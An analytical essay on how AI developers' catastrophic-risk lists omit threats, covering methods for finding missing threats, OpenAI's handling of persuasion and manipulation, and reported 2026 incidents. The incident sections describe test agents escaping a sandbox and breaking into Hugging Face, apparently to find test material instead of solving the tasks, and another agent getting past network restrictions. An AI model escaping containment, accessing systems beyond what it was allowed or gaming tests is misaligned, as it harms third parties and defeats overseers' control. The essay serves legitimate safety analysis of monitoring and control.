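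At least three of these methods could plausibly find the grid accident before anyone died, so it is reasonable to ask developers to look for missing threats. None of the methods could reliably find a threat that depends on an undiscovered ability. A fair standard would hold a developer responsible for threats that a known method would have found with reasonable effort, but not for every threat that later emerges. Defenders of short lists can object that these methods have little record of success with frontier AI. That is a good reason to start with small trials and avoid promising too much, but it doesn't justify using no systematic method at all.

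### When to stop looking

A search for missing threats could go on indefinitely, so the developer needs a rule for ending it. If the developer stops because the release date has arrived, an assessor learns nothing from that about how much remains to be found.

One rule is to stop after answering a fixed set of questions. STPA suits this rule because it asks the same four questions about each control action. The control actions in Mylius's example are numbered up to at least 24, which makes at least 96 questions. An assessor could check for blanks and then read a sample of the answers. But a complete set of answers covers only the system in the diagram, so the assessor would need to check separately whether the diagram leaves anything out. Mylius also suggests using STPA to check what an existing safety case covers.

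Another rule uses two teams that search separately. Suppose the first team finds *a* threats, the second finds *b*, and *m* threats appear on both lists. The second team has found a fraction *m*/*a* of the first team's threats. If it found the same fraction of all the threats that exist, then the total number is roughly:

N ≈ (a × b) / m

Two teams can search for threats independently and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many threats both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. If the teams find 20 and 15 threats and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 25 (20 × 15 ÷ 12). Together they have found 23 different threats, so about two are missing. If only five are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 30, so about half are missing and they should keep looking.

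The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. AI researchers have often read the same papers, so two teams are likely to find the same threats and miss the same ones. Both teams are also likely to miss obscure threats. Both problems make the estimate of missing threats too low. A small estimate is therefore only a weak reason to stop searching, while a large one is a fairly good reason to continue, unless the teams deliberately searched different areas.

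An assessor could also test the searchers on threats the assessor already knows about. For example, a national cybersecurity agency might have a secret list of ten ways to attack a power grid. It could ask the developer's team to search for such attacks and then tell the team only how many of the ten it had found. Finding nine would be some evidence that the team's method works, while finding only two would leave the team little basis for calling its search thorough. The agency could keep the missed attacks secret, but it would have good reason to make sure somebody dealt with them.

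All these rules count threats, but the developer needs to know how much risk remains. In the earlier example, the developer could accept a 0.5% risk from unlisted threats. Two missing threats with a 0.05% risk each would stay well below that limit, but one with a 2% risk would exceed it. The developer would also need a reason to think that its searchers find severe threats more easily than minor ones. They might if they work backwards from catastrophic outcomes, but a severe threat can also have an obscure cause.

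A company should search longer for missing threats when more is at stake. Mylius argues that the resources a company devotes to preventing a threat should be in proportion to how severe it could be. A small update to an old model might need only a quick check of what has changed. A model far more capable than its predecessors would justify several teams and an outside assessor.

Even a thorough search goes out of date. In 2023 OpenAI planned to repeat its capability tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. A developer could repeat its search for threats at the same points. It should also search again when people start using a model in a new way. For example, if a power company connects an existing model to its grid, every switch the model can now operate adds a control action to the diagram and four more questions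 to answer, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

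## What incidents and revised lists show about omissions

Developers have used capability lists for three years, long enough for some omissions to become apparent. They have removed some threats from the lists and added others, and in 2026 models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. These revisions and incidents can reveal a gap in a list, but they are weaker evidence of how dangerous the gap is.

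### Persuasion and manipulation

In April 2025 OpenAI deliberately dropped persuasion as a category from its framework. The worry had been that a model could help swing an election or produce highly effective propaganda. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing its models for this risk before release.

OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't fit its five criteria. It said it would instead rely on its product rules, its investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. An AI safety researcher from outside the company gave Goldman and Kahn some plausible reasons for the change: persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and it is vaguer and less clearly harmful than help with weapons or hacking. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that talking to a chatbot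 could make people question conspiracy theories. A test that measured only whether a model changes minds would count this as dangerous.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it.

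Harm to individual children, however serious, falls far short of OpenAI's severity criterion. Radsch's example of authoritarian states comes closer, because a government could try to manipulate a whole population. Etzioni and Bogen raise a bigger problem for OpenAI's rule, which is that a threat can become more dangerous and still fail the criteria, for example because nobody has a good test for it. The removal also made Bogen's concern harder to check, because OpenAI ended the assessments that could have shown whether its models were becoming more persuasive.

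*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* faults much of the 2025 version but supports the removal of persuasion. Its author worries somewhat about models that manipulate or deceive people, but less about their ability to change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

Google made a similar distinction five months later, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. That threshold requires severe harm, so talking someone out of a conspiracy theory wouldn't count. As Flynn and colleagues describe it, people's beliefs and behaviour must also change "over the course of interactions with the model". Propaganda that a model writes and people read elsewhere was one of the main worries about persuasion, but it seems to fall outside the threshold, so Google's new entry doesn't fully cover what OpenAI removed.

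OpenAI named harmful manipulation again in May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess manipulation, so OpenAI probably restored the category more because of the law than because of a new finding about the danger. The Preparedness Framework still omits the category, and OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

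OpenAI's Model Spec has also changed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version includes honesty and human agency among its five core values and calls for models to help users make their own decisions. These values would count against manipulating users. But OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document, and a statement of how a model should behave doesn't measure what it could do for someone who got around its training.

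OpenAI and Google could agree on all the facts about manipulation and still disagree about whether to list it. OpenAI's criteria require that the threat be measurable and that the harm be sudden or impossible to remedy, and Google has neither requirement. A threat may be missing from a list because of the selection rule, so outsiders can't infer from its absence that it is small. Google's decision to list manipulation doesn't prove that the threat is large, either. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Goldman and Kahn that AI's persuasive abilities in areas like politics were "still a contested issue".

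### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident of 2026 involved a threat already on OpenAI's list. In July the company was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment, and broke into Hugging Face.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for material that would help them with the test, instead of solving the tasks they were given. The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with such tests, and Hugging Face reported no effect on its other customer-facing services. OpenAI said several models took part, mainly an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

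The damage was far below what the frameworks count as catastrophic, but the incident is still useful as a near miss because it shows which protections failed. It could have exposed a missing category, a missing threat model or a neglected setting.

The category wasn't missing. OpenAI had tracked cyberattack since 2023 and had already rated models at its High threshold.

OpenAI had only partly accounted for this threat model. Many of its cyber safeguards protect against people who misuse a released model, but nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had considered models that act against their developer's wishes, both in its Research Categories and in its safeguards against misalignment. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it unclear in 2025 exactly when those safeguards would apply.

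The clearest gap was in the coverage of models still in development. The 2025 framework required sufficient safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold, so an unreleased model in a test could have dangerous cyber abilities without triggering the strongest requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the main training runs of its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. The company hadn't monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

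OpenAI also underestimated what the escaped model could do and so wasn't monitoring it, according to Constantin's account of remarks by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Even a complete list wouldn't protect a developer that misjudges its model on a listed item. But a rule to monitor every test that uses tools would have applied however capable OpenAI thought the model was.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the original incident, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. This is good evidence that the neglected setting mattered, although OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it already understood.

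An alert also has to lead to action. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and reached the internet. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Both accounts could be true if the reviewer started promptly but nobody stopped the run right away.

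eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models got into real organisations' systems during evaluations. This suggests that several developers had paid too little attention to the same setting, so comparing OpenAI's framework with its competitors' might not have exposed the gap.

A developer that started from outcomes might also have missed this problem. If it had divided harms by who acts and when, it would have had a branch for models that act without direction before release. OpenAI could have put its Research Categories in that branch, which would then have looked covered. To find the problem, someone would also have had to ask which safeguards were running during tests.

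Defenders of short lists can cite OpenAI's later handling of Astra, where a listed threshold changed what the company did long before release. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required. But the decision came only weeks after the attack, so it isn't clear that the threshold would have had the same effect without the attack.

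### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI also introduced stronger isolation for research work and required more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. This closes much of the gap in that setting, but someone still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol, and a misjudgement of that kind contributed to the July incident.

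These measures extended protection to earlier stages of a model's life and added no threat category. This fits the diagnosis that OpenAI had neglected a setting.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new kinds of complexity.

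By November OpenAI had built the requirement into its research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs output from a model, a service called Control Room checks whether the job still has permission to run. If someone decides to stop the job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, no job can get output. Once a person or a monitor has decided to stop a job, this could shorten a delay like the one California alleges in September. The software can confirm that a job has an approved safety case, but it can't assess whether the argument in it is sound.

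OpenAI also concluded from the July attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. In its November account of how it manages risk, the company says that frontier models should train without live internet access and that it monitors all internal deployments in which these models use tools.

That month OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

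- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

OpenAI hopes that the assessors will find "failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce's task is the closest to a search for omissions, but it concerns alignment evaluations. None of the four is assigned to draw up its own list of catastrophic threats and compare it with OpenAI's, so a category missing from OpenAI's list, such as manipulation, could easily stay off it.

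Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, later proposed limits that depend less on a list. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want industry-wide thresholds, and that developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI treats as a rough guide to general capability. A model could reach such a threshold without being dangerous in any listed way, so the requirement could apply before anyone had identified the threat. But developers would still need some account of the threats to decide what the safeguards should protect against.

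### Looking for a severe harm outside every list

Manipulation is on one company's list, and the Hugging Face attack belonged to a category that OpenAI already tracked. An event from 2025 or 2026 that was severe enough to belong on a list, but that no list covered, would be stronger evidence against short lists. No such event appears to be publicly known.

Medical advice is a possible source of unlisted harm. Business Today carries a headline about a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking seizure medication. If the claim is true, the advice could have done serious harm, and none of the three companies has a threshold for bad medical advice. However, the allegation concerns one person, far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and below the 50 in its legal document. The companies followed their own rules when they left such cases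 to other policies.

Harm from the same mistake could add up across many users. Suppose people asked chatbots for medical advice 100 million times a year, and one answer in 50,000 led to a death. These invented figures would mean 2,000 deaths a year, enough to reach OpenAI's number if separate deaths are counted together. The threat would probably still not meet OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because the developer could notice the pattern and correct the model. California's definition would exclude it because the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident. A large total harm could therefore stay off the lists even if everyone knew about it.

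### Whether a revision shows learning or pressure

Developers may change their policies as they come to understand the risks better, as METR notes, but they also revise them for legal, commercial and political reasons. Outsiders can seldom see which reason decided a change. This complicates a common defense of short lists, which is that developers will correct them.

Sources disagree about why OpenAI made its recent changes. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company told reporters in August that its new measures were part of a general tightening as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. ITPro attributes the agreements with outside evaluators to political pressure, and OpenAI linked them to a voluntary accord it had signed with the White House. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good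 Evaluators* that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. He welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In 2023 the team's job was to look for unknown categories of risk, so whether it still exists would affect how much anyone should expect from future revisions.

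A revision is better evidence of learning if the developer names the finding that led to it and if the change burdens the developer. OpenAI's new monitoring meets both conditions. It addresses a specific failure, and the company says that its stricter security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. When OpenAI removed persuasion, however, it cited selection criteria instead of a new finding and reduced its own testing duties. The removal is therefore poor evidence that the risk had shrunk, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted for commercial reasons, as Etzioni suspected.

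Outside pressure can also correct a real omission. OpenAI may have put manipulation back on a list because the EU made it do so, rather than because of its own research, but the assessments could still find something important. Whether the threat belongs on the list depends on how much harm it could do, not on why the company added it.

### Why visible incidents are a poor sample

The public learns of only some incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other events. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. If so, the public knew of at most about a third of the cases. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

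No court has tested these claims, and the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Replying to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

Full disclosure wouldn't solve the problem, because some harms are easier to notice than others. OpenAI was running hacking tests, so its agents had the tools to break into computer systems. Intrusions leave records that investigators can use to reconstruct what happened, but a person who has been gradually manipulated by a chatbot may never realise it. A count of incidents could therefore make cyberattack look like the main danger even if manipulation did more harm.

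Catastrophes are also too rare for a clean record to be very informative. If each major release had the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability of none in *n* releases would be:

P(no catastrophe) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% risk per release, a developer would have about a 21% chance of making 30 releases without a catastrophe. A record of 30 safe releases therefore can't rule out a risk five times the 1% limit in the earlier examples. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was no more than 1%, the developer would need 299 releases without a catastrophe. That figure assumes the releases are alike, but each new model may be able to do things its predecessors could not.
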